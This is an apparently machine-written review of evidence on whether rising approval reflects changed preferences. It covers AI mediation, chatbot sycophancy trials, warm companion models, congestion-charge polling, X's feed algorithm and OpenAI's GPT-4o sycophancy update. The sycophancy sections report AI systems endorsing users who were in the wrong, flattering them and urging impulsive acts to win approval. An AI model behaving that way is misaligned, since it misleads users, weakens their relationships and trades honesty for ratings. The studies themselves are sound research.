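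| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence is stronger for the first two rows than for the others. Views on Brexit did not change. On asylum, the discussion turned a minority into a narrow majority, so the result of a vote would have depended on whether the organisers held it before or after the discussion.

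These ratings are stated positions on policy, which mix preferences with beliefs about what a policy would do, so the study cannot show that preferences changed. It also cannot show whether the new positions lasted, because the assembly took up three new questions at each meeting over its three weeks.

### What endorsement measures

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement in their groups did not change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation reduced disagreement and that exposure to other people's views alone would not have. The comparison is useful because any drift from answering the same questions twice should have appeared in both sets of groups. It is imperfect because the researchers recruited the unmediated groups separately and did not ask them for critiques. However, groups also converged after reading human-written statements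 that beat the machine's, and those groups wrote no critiques either.

People moved after reading a joint statement but not after reading the others' arguments in full, which counts slightly against the view that reasons changed their minds. A good summary may make the arguments easier to take in, but people may also go along with whatever they are told is their group's view. Members who endorsed the final statement more strongly ended up closer to the others' original positions. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement let people shift, but it could equally be that people who had already shifted liked the statement more.

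People can endorse a statement without changing their minds. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, not necessarily what they deeply believe. A participant might also endorse a statement because she thinks it reports the disagreement fairly. In that case, her high rating is a good sign for the process but weak evidence of how she would vote.

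Some critics object to making endorsement the target at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views together. The article concludes from several such objections that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. Members of Tessler's groups have some of that power through their own critiques, but they cannot see why the machine chose one draft over fifteen others.

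The study has good evidence both that the statement was better and that the group's views changed, but the endorsement ratings alone cannot show how much each contributed to the group's agreement. To help separate the two, researchers could show the final statement to people who began with the same opinions but took no part in the discussion, and ask whether they agree with it. If they endorsed it as strongly as the group did, the group's agreement could be attributed to the statement rather than to the change in views.

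### Advice that flatters

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them more than they deserve. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post used, the forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average.

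In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and for the other half it disapproved. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the flattering chatbot than with the disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

| Rating after the conversation | Difference with flattery |
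|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.61 |

So people approved more of the chatbot that left them surer of themselves and less ready to apologise. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". In letters to the other person in a dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read unflattering responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattering ones. People trusted a response less when Cheng and colleagues told them it came from an AI system than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

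The conversations mainly changed people's beliefs about who was right. A person who thinks she did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise, even if she cares about her friend as much as ever. Because everyone talked to a chatbot that took a side, it is also unclear whether flattery raised people's confidence or disapproval lowered it. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral chatbot as a baseline but found that people often took neutral responses as mild approval. They report no follow-up, so the effect may have faded by the next day.

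A later experiment suggests that disapproval accounts for part of the gap. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that had its validating language removed. Among 1,099 people who discussed conflicts, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so both results can be right.

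In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The advice favoured whatever each person was already inclined to do, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. Most of the experts they surveyed had expected the advice to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that users learned something from the advice and allowed for the flattery.

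The disagreement with Cheng and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because people converged less when Conlon and Schwardmann made the advice more sycophantic. Extra flattery therefore had an effect in the expected direction, but a weaker one than the information that came with it. The two studies differ more on approval, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice. People may want comfort after a quarrel but accuracy when making a decision, although neither experiment tested this.

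### Liking less and wanting more

All of these conversations took place within an hour or so. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions told jokes, professed feelings and showed an interest in getting to know the user. The researchers set the amount of warmth precisely by directly adjusting the model's internal activity.

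Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she barely enjoys. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People also felt less understood over the weeks. Yet they became sadder at the end of conversations, especially with the warmer versions, and by the end of the month users of those versions were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship than users of the colder ones.

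That last figure is the closest thing in these trials to a changed preference. Kirk and colleagues had asked the same question before the month began, and they assigned the versions at random. But the warmer versions were still slightly more engaging on the last day, so people could have learned that AI companionship was more pleasant than they had thought. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the question may have meant something different to them by then.

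Kirk and colleagues also classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. Most of the group would therefore probably have shown it with a cold version too. Some must also have been classified this way by chance, since four weeks of ratings give only a rough idea of any one person's trend.

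A designer who used ratings from the first conversation would choose a warm version and overestimate how much users would enjoy it later. A designer who asked users after four weeks whether they wanted to continue might also choose a warm version, because users had become attached to it. Neither measure would show that the warmer versions brought no detectable improvement in loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing.

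The chatbot's manner also changed what people believed about AI. By the end of the month, users of the warmer versions were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious and can feel pleasure or pain. Everyone was talking to the same underlying model and answering a question about AI in general, so the true answer was the same for all of them, and good evidence about AI consciousness cannot explain the difference between the groups.

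No group went without AI altogether. The closest was a second trial, in which 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later. By then the warmth of that conversation had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship or their beliefs about consciousness. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparing one conversation with twenty is less reliable. In the twenty-conversation trial, they took their last measurements as the four weeks ended, so it is unknown whether the effects of repeated contact would also have disappeared.

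### Three weeks of agreement

In the main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or were in a group without AI. The researchers chose conversation topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People normally said they would rather take a personal problem to friends and family than to their chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being easily understood by a chatbot leads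 people to hold their friends to a higher standard.

If so, the chatbot changed how people evaluate something else, which is closer to a change in preference than a new opinion about a quarrel. But people may also have learned that a chatbot was more helpful than they expected. We can't use the group without AI to tell which happened, because its members filled in only the first and last surveys, while the researchers measured both of these outcomes every week. The results therefore compare one chatbot with another.

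Several expected harms did not appear. Compared with the neutral version, three weeks of flattery did not significantly reduce people's intellectual humility, make them feel less understood by others, or lead them to rate themselves further above average.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

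Other long trials give reason for caution in interpreting changes over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues compared chatbots that knew about their users with one that did not. Growing familiarity raised ratings of usefulness and closeness more than personalisation did. However, everyone used a chatbot each day, and anyone who missed a session had to leave the study, so the final ratings excluded anyone who quit out of dislike.

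*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a three-week study in which people increasingly turned to a sycophantic chatbot as an authority on personal questions. A direct test found no difference between this trend and the trend for a balanced chatbot (p = 0.99), so the study doesn't show that flattery was responsible. The increase was statistically significant only for the sycophantic chatbot, but use may have grown in both groups, with the increase for the balanced one too uncertain to count as significant.

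### Persuaded or pleased

A defender of the AI mediator can say that deliberation is supposed to change people's minds. If someone changes her position on prisons after hearing a good argument, her later view deserves more weight than her earlier one, for the same reason that the ten voters' later views did once they learned the true costs of a mechanism. Relying only on the views people held before they talked would make discussion pointless.

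Some evidence suggests that people respond to the quality of reasons. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justification was poor. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. The defence is therefore sound in principle, but it applies to a particular system only if reasons caused the change in people's views, and approval ratings are poor evidence of that.

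*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation made them enjoy the conversations. People also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Enjoyment ratings would therefore mostly reflect how much a chatbot had validated people, and fairness ratings would partly reflect whether it had taken their side.

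True examples can still mislead people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with help from a chatbot. The rule was that every number was even. Someone who suspects that the numbers must rise by two will feel surer after seeing 8, 10, 12, although that sequence fits both rules. She would have learned that she was wrong from seeing 14, 2, 30. An ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to supply confirming examples. People who saw random sequences that fitted the rule discovered it 29.5 per cent of the time, nearly five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot.

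Most political questions have no correct answer to check people's views against, but how those views move offers some clues about the cause. Suppose two people rate a policy at 40 and 60 out of 100. If a system flatters them both, they might end at 30 and 70. If it gives them the same good information, they might end at 50 and 56. A system that pushes its own view could move them to 60 and 80, leaving them as far apart as before. Tessler and colleagues observed convergence, as did Conlon and Schwardmann. This counts against flattery as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out conformity, which would also bring people together.

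An experiment could separate conformity from persuasion by showing some groups a joint statement with its reasons and others only the conclusion. If both sets of groups changed their views by the same amount, the reasons would have made no difference. Adding a version that praised the readers would measure the effect of flattery. Participants could then hear the best case against their new position and rate that position again some weeks later. Views based on good reasons should hold up fairly well, unless the opposing case is stronger.

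The wording of the final question also matters. *LLMs as Oracles* compared a model's original responses with those of a retrained version. People tended to choose the originals when asked only which they preferred at that moment. More of them, though not a clear majority, chose the retrained version when asked to take self-discovery into account.

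## Field evidence: support for policies and digital systems before and after people live with them

The longest trials of conversational AI lasted about a month, whereas pollsters often ask about public policies before they take effect and keep asking for years. Some of the best polling records concern congestion charges, which are fees for driving into a busy part of a city. These charges are mechanisms too, although officials designed the ones described below without AI.

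### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor had publicly promised not to introduce road tolls. But after the 2002 election the party needed the Greens' support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a congestion charge. The trial started in January 2006, and the authorities suspended the charge before a referendum that September. In the city, 53 per cent of valid votes were for keeping the charge, and the authorities reintroduced it in 2007.

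*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) brings together six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charges. The table shows five of them.

| Survey | Yes | No | Undecided | Yes, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
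| December 2007 | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
| 2011 | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

Between 2006 and 2007 the yes share rose by only 4 points, while the no share fell by 15 and the undecided share more than doubled. Many opponents seem to have lost interest without becoming supporters. The last column, which is the figure people usually quote, makes the shift to support after the referendum look larger than it was. The 2007 survey also covered only the city, where support ran about 3 points higher than in the county as a whole.

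The referendum result depended on who was entitled to vote. Some surrounding municipalities held referendums with no legal force, and adding their votes to the total gives a majority against the charges. Eliasson points out that this total is badly skewed, because the only surrounding municipalities that held a vote had centre-right majorities and polls showing opposition to the charges. People living inside the charging zone also paid more on average than those outside it.

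### Why Stockholm changed its mind

Eliasson found that beliefs about the charges' effect on congestion changed too little to account for the rise in support, although most commentators think people changed their minds because they saw the benefits. Traffic into and out of the zone did fall by about 22 per cent, and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent. But those beliefs improved somewhat when the charges began and by 2010 had fallen back to roughly their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Support also rose among people who held the same beliefs about the charges' effects. Among those who thought the charges brought "some benefits", it rose from a low of 35 per cent to a high of 77, and among those who thought the charges had no effect, it more than tripled.

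That comparison has a weakness, because each survey questioned different people. A driver who came to support the charges in 2006 because the roads were clearer might forget by 2011 what they used to be like and answer that the charges made no difference. She would then count as a supporter who saw no benefits, even though the benefits had persuaded her. Eliasson suggests such forgetting is common, since 15 to 20 per cent of the population move in any year and even more of the workforce start or change jobs.

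Drivers may also have found it easier to adapt than they had feared. Private car trips into and out of the zone fell by around 30 per cent, but the changes drivers reported add up to a fall of only 5 to 10 per cent, so they failed to notice about three-quarters of the change. People are unlikely to resent an adjustment they haven't noticed making, and support among those who paid most often rose from 15 to 53 per cent. But support followed the same path among people without cars, who had no driving to give up.

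Another possibility is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Suppose the charge would cost a driver 20 kronor per trip and save her time worth 15 kronor, and she counts losses double. Before the charge exists, introducing it scores 15 − 40 = −25, so she opposes it. Once she is used to it, abolishing it would give her back 20 kronor but lose her the time saved, which scores 20 − 30 = −10, so she opposes that too. She weighs time and money the same way in both cases. The survey question also stayed the same, but a yes vote in 2005 meant introducing the charges, while in 2011 it meant keeping them.

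Support barely fell when the charges stopped, though it should have fallen if people supported them only out of attachment to the status quo. The referendum took place while nobody was paying, and 53 per cent voted yes, the same share as in the county-wide survey that April. Because support was slightly higher in the city than in the county, there may have been a small decline. Either people still thought of the charges as normal after a short break, or they had some other reason to vote for them.

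Eliasson's preferred explanation is that people came to put the charges in a different category. Few people have feelings about the efficient use of road space, so most judge a congestion charge by what it seems to resemble, such as a tax or an environmental measure. While politicians fought over the trial in moral terms, support fell even among drivers who would never pay. The share of positive newspaper articles then rose from 3 to 42 per cent during the trial. After the referendum, a centre-right government spent the revenue on a motorway bypass, which suggested that the charges were no longer an attack on driving.

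This explanation fits the rise among people without cars, but Eliasson admits that it is partly speculative. The charges also came to fund the bypass, which benefited motorists, so some of them may have approved of the charges for that reason. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, had put more weight on the effects on traffic and on people's general environmental and political attitudes.

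Voters who have lived with a policy evidently can't be relied on to report what they thought before it, so asking them afterwards whether they changed their minds does not help much. Between 2005 and 2006, the share intending to vote yes rose by about 19 points, and in 2006, 29 per cent of respondents said they had become more positive that year. When a 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13 per cent said so.

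Eliasson concludes that preferences in Stockholm do not seem to be stable, and worries that planners could treat this as permission to impose whatever people will later accept. The worry is reasonable, but the surveys measured voting intentions, which may have shifted partly because the use of the revenue, the political parties' positions and the choice on offer changed. Living with a charge also doesn't guarantee majority support for it. Gothenburg introduced congestion charges in January 2013, and most of its voters rejected them in a consultative referendum in 2014.

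### New York's toll and the wording of polls

In June 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul halted a planned toll on driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. Voters across New York State approved of the halt by 45 to 23 per cent, according to Siena Research Institute (2025). By August, 59 per cent wanted her to stop the toll permanently, Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2024) reported. She revived it that autumn at $9. In December, Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2024) found 51 per cent against the new plan and 29 per cent in favour.

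New York's congestion toll took effect on 5 January 2025. By March, New York City voters had moved from opposing it by 56 to 32 per cent to supporting it by 42 to 35 per cent, according to The Hill's *New York support for congestion pricing rises as Trump moves against policy*. Streetsblog Mass (2026) attributes the change to voters experiencing the toll's benefits.

However, the question had changed too. In December, Siena asked voters whether they supported or opposed Hochul's reintroduction of the toll, one of its pollsters told NY1 (2025). From March, it asked whether the toll should remain or be eliminated, after giving voters one sentence of Hochul's case for it and one of President Trump's case against it. Voters could also answer that they were in the middle, as 16 per cent of city voters did.

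The same month, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that city voters opposed the toll by 54 to 41 per cent. The two polls found almost the same level of support, but their figures for opposition differed by 19 points. Only 45 per cent of voters in Quinnipiac's poll approved of Trump's move to end the toll, so some of the toll's opponents did not approve of the move.

A poll released in early 2025 by the Partnership for New York City, a business group, showed an even larger gap. Only 27 per cent of voters across the state supported the toll and 47 per cent opposed it, close to Siena's 29 to 51 before the toll began. Yet 59 per cent said that Trump should allow it to continue. Some of them may have objected to a president overruling the state, and others may have disliked the toll but not wanted another upheaval.

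Siena then repeated its new question, which makes the later polls easier to compare.

| Siena poll of state voters, 2025 | Toll should remain | Toll should be eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| March | 33% | 40% |
| May | 39% | 41% |
| June | 37% | 44% |

These figures come from Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025), whose June survey had a margin of error of 4.4 points. They show no clear trend as people spent longer with the toll. All three polls were taken after the toll began, so they can't show how much its introduction changed opinion.

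Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, gives a better estimate from a panel of surveys in New York City before and after the toll began. Support rose from 38 to 41 per cent, much less than the 10-point rise in Siena's city figures. People also became more familiar with the policy and learned more about how it worked, which Yang thinks explains at least part of the increase. Their opinions seemed to depend more on their beliefs about the policy than on their personal experience of it, and most of the small increase looks like learning.

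The later evidence is less direct. Kessler (2026) wrote in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, published for an advocacy group after 600 days of tolling, that traffic in the zone was moving 11 per cent faster and that polling had flipped almost immediately. Siena's polling did flip among city voters, but voters statewide still favoured eliminating the toll in June 2025. In *Election Recap*, Colon (2026) counted Governor Hochul's re-election in November 2026 among several victories for supporters of public transport, but an election for governor involves too many other issues to measure support for one toll.

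### Approval that rises within days

Approval can also rise before people have had time to learn much from experience. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) compared people's views in the days just before and just after three changes took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. People viewed each change more favourably once it had begun.

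Laurin attributes this to rationalisation, in which people play up the good side of something they have to live with. They do this somewhat while a change is approaching and more once it arrives. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, she says people start "twisting our perceptions" to feel better. The short interval is the main strength of her design. People had known for weeks or months that each change was coming, so its first few days told them little about its long-run effects.

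Rationalisation resembles Elster's sour grapes, and it does not have to involve a change in preferences. A San Franciscan who decides that she never found bottled water very convenient has revised her view of the facts, but she might still choose a bottle if the ban ended. Studies that cover only a few days also cannot show whether the extra approval lasts.

Similar rationalisation could explain part of the jump in Stockholm, including among people without cars. It explains the earlier decline less well. People who rationalise what they expect should have warmed to the charges as the trial approached, but support fell from 43 to 34 per cent. The political fight may have outweighed the effect. In New York, Yang's 3 points are roughly what rationalisation might produce, but learning could produce them just as easily.

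The effect seems to be stronger for some issues than for others. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after the Supreme Court recognised them in *Roe v. Wade*, but the court's decision on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less. A designer who holds a vote a week after introducing a mechanism risks counting a boost in support that a bad rule might also have received.

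### Decades under a political system

People live with political systems for far longer than they live with road tolls. *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, by Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, uses surveys from more than 110 countries to test whether people who have lived longer under democracy support it more. Simply comparing countries would not settle this, because countries whose people already favour democracy are more likely to become and stay democratic.

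They therefore compare people of different ages within the same country and across surveys taken at different times. Take a hypothetical country that was democratic until 1970 and again from 1990. By 2010, a citizen born in 1950 has spent 40 years under democracy and one born in 1970 has spent 20, although they share a nationality and a current government. Such comparisons across many countries with different histories can separate the effect of exposure to democracy from the effect of age.

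Popular demand might still have brought democracy about, so an earlier version of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper uses regional waves of democratisation. A country is more likely to become democratic when its neighbours do, and the method assumes that the wave affects its citizens' attitudes only by changing how long they live under democracy. The researchers also study immigrants, whose past exposure to democracy differs even when they now live under the same institutions. People who emigrate are not typical of their countries, but both methods, like the main comparison, indicate that longer exposure leads to stronger support.

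Almost all of the effect comes from democracies that performed well on economic growth, corruption, peace and stability, and public services. If people grew fond of whatever system they lived under, support should also grow under failing democracies. This is evidence against the more pessimistic reading of von Weizsäcker's adaptive preferences, in which lasting support is weak evidence of an institution's merits. Much of the change could also be learning. Someone who has seen elections followed by paved roads and honest courts has good reason to think democracy works, and can come to support it without any change in her values.

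Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln come closer to measuring a change in values in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007). The Allied powers divided Germany after the Second World War for reasons unrelated to Germans' views on the welfare state. Communist governments then ran the East for four decades, until reunification in 1990 put both halves under the same laws. In surveys from 1997 and 2002, people said whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for the financial security of groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old.

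East Germans favoured a larger role for the state than West Germans did, even after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for differences in income and other economic incentives. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism longer. It was also shrinking, at a rate that would close it in one to two generations.

Migration complicates the comparison because about three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who most disliked state control were the most likely to leave, the remaining population would have favoured the state more without anyone changing their mind. But departures alone would not explain why attitudes in the East and West later converged. The convergence fits better with the idea that institutions shape attitudes and that new institutions gradually reshape them.

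Even here, preferences are hard to separate from beliefs. An East German might think the state should support pensioners because she cares more about equality, or because she has seen the state do it and doesn't trust private insurers. Either reason could produce the same answer to the surveys' questions about the role of the state. Still, current laws and incomes cannot easily explain the difference, so this is stronger evidence of changed values than the polls on road tolls.

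### X's feed, switched on and off

For a deployed algorithm, the closest equivalent is an experiment on the social network X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 active US users in the summer of 2023. X offered a chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. At the start, 76 per cent of participants were using the algorithmic feed, the default. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

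This produced two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on and one that switched it off. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with similar users whose setting stayed the same.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
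| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to what users did while the algorithm was on. A browser extension recorded the posts that some participants saw in each feed. Political activists accounted for 27 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5 per cent in the chronological one, while news organisations accounted for 11 and 27 per cent. Conservative posts were also more common in the algorithmic feed. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and the accounts users follow stay in their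 chronological feeds too.

The researchers checked this by working out what participants' chronological feeds would contain at the end of the study. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off would therefore not have returned people to the feed they had before.

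Whether their opinions would have lasted is less certain, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The evidence that switching it off changes nothing comes from other people, who had mostly been on the default feed for some time. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may have responded differently because they were unusual in some way, such as wanting more control over what they read. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the difference, but they cannot rule out unrecorded ones.

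In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The results from X suggest that the algorithms may still have influenced those attitudes earlier, because removing an influence can be quite different from never having had it, as in the models of populations with a memory. Researchers therefore can't find out what voters thought before exposure by turning the mechanism off and asking voters who have already been exposed.

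Few of these changes are clearly changes in preference. Opinions about Zelensky or the investigations into Trump depend heavily on what people have read, and the two feeds showed them different material. The ranking of policy areas comes closest to a preference, because a person who ranks crime above health care is saying what she wants the government to focus on, but she may rank it higher because her feed has convinced her that crime is rising. The lack of any effect on party identity suggests that deeper attachments did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, notes that these may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks.

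The study also did not measure whether users approved of the feed. It found that the algorithm kept them using X, which a company could easily mistake for approval. The effect on politics is specific to X at the time of the study, since the company can change its algorithm.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

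ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward when training the update. OpenAI wrote that the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can also favour agreeable answers. It believed the new reward, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

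OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no cause for concern, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. After the full release, people quickly began posting examples of the model praising absurd ideas.

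Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users that training on approval can make a model worse in ways the approval does not reflect, and the episode confirms this outside the laboratory. It provides no evidence of lasting changes in users' preferences. People may have preferred agreeable answers all along, and the training could have responded to that. The update was in general use for only a few days, and OpenAI's accounts contain no measurements of what users wanted before and after it. If anything, wider use turned opinion against the model, although people who post complaints are not a random sample.

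OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A few months later, in August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. Some said they had lost a friend. Months of conversation may have taught these users to enjoy GPT-4o's company, but they may also have liked its manner from the first day or, like Stockholm's drivers, objected to losing something they were used to.

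## How a study can tell changed preferences from learning and changed circumstances

Like the protests over GPT-4o, any rise in approval has more than one possible explanation. Outcomes may have improved, voters may have learned something, their preferences may have changed, or opponents may have left. Researchers can rule out some of these by adding votes, comparison groups and follow-ups. To identify a change in preferences, they also have to measure preferences separately from votes.

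### One vote or two

A study cannot isolate any of the four reasons from a single vote taken after exposure. If 62 per cent of the people living under a rule approve of it, the same share may have approved before they started living under it.

Votes taken before and after exposure to the mechanism show whether approval rose. If researchers record who cast each vote, they can also isolate the effect of departures by checking how the people who later left had voted at the start. Any change among those who stayed could still come from better outcomes, learning, new values, or unrelated events such as an election campaign.

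Asking people beforehand can affect the result, because they may try to stay consistent or guess what the study is about. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this on 13,163 Americans by randomly varying whether they answered a question once or twice. Asking twice usually made the measured effects a little smaller. In one sample, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1 per cent of the US budget raised support for it by 8.9 points out of 100 among people asked once, and 6.5 points among people asked before and after.

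Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking people twice in most studies, because knowing each person's starting point removes a lot of random variation. They cite an earlier estimate that reliably detecting a small effect takes about 1,000 people if each is asked once, but 200 to 600 if each is asked twice. The bias also tends to make a study understate changes in approval, which is safer than overstating them.

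### Answers that change for no reason

People often answer the same question differently even when nothing has happened in between. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent on hard pairs, where several considerations favoured each patient.

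Inconsistency of this size can look like persuasion. Suppose that 300 of 500 people lean towards a rule and 200 lean against it, and that everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer a tenth of the time. The rule gets about 290 votes in each of two polls, but about 45 people switch from opposing it to supporting it, and about 45 switch the other way. The 45 new supporters are 21 per cent of the 210 people who opposed the rule in the first poll. A researcher who followed only those opponents would report that a fifth of them had been persuaded, although nobody had changed their mind.

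Researchers therefore need to know how often people switch answers before exposure begins, which they can measure by asking the same questions at least twice during that period. They can then check whether exposure produces more switching than usual, or switching mostly in one direction.

Some of the instability in the kidney study was probably more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. About half the participants belonged to groups that came to rely more heavily on whichever features of the patients mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and suggest also asking people for their reasons. If two weeks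 of answering questions can shift people's judgements, researchers running a before-and-after study could easily credit a mechanism with changes that would have happened without it.

### When people change the standard they judge by

Another problem with ratings is that a person who scores a rule's fairness out of 10 has to decide what counts as a 10. Health researchers have studied this for decades because illness and treatment can change how patients judge their own health, an effect called response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways it can happen.

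A person's answer to the same question can change through recalibration. A man who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after he has felt the worse pain of a kidney stone. Answers can also change through reprioritisation, as when someone left disabled by a car crash comes to care more about friendships than about physical ability. In reconceptualisation, the question takes on a new meaning for the person answering it. For example, after a period of depression, a patient may start to count exhaustion as part of her mental health.

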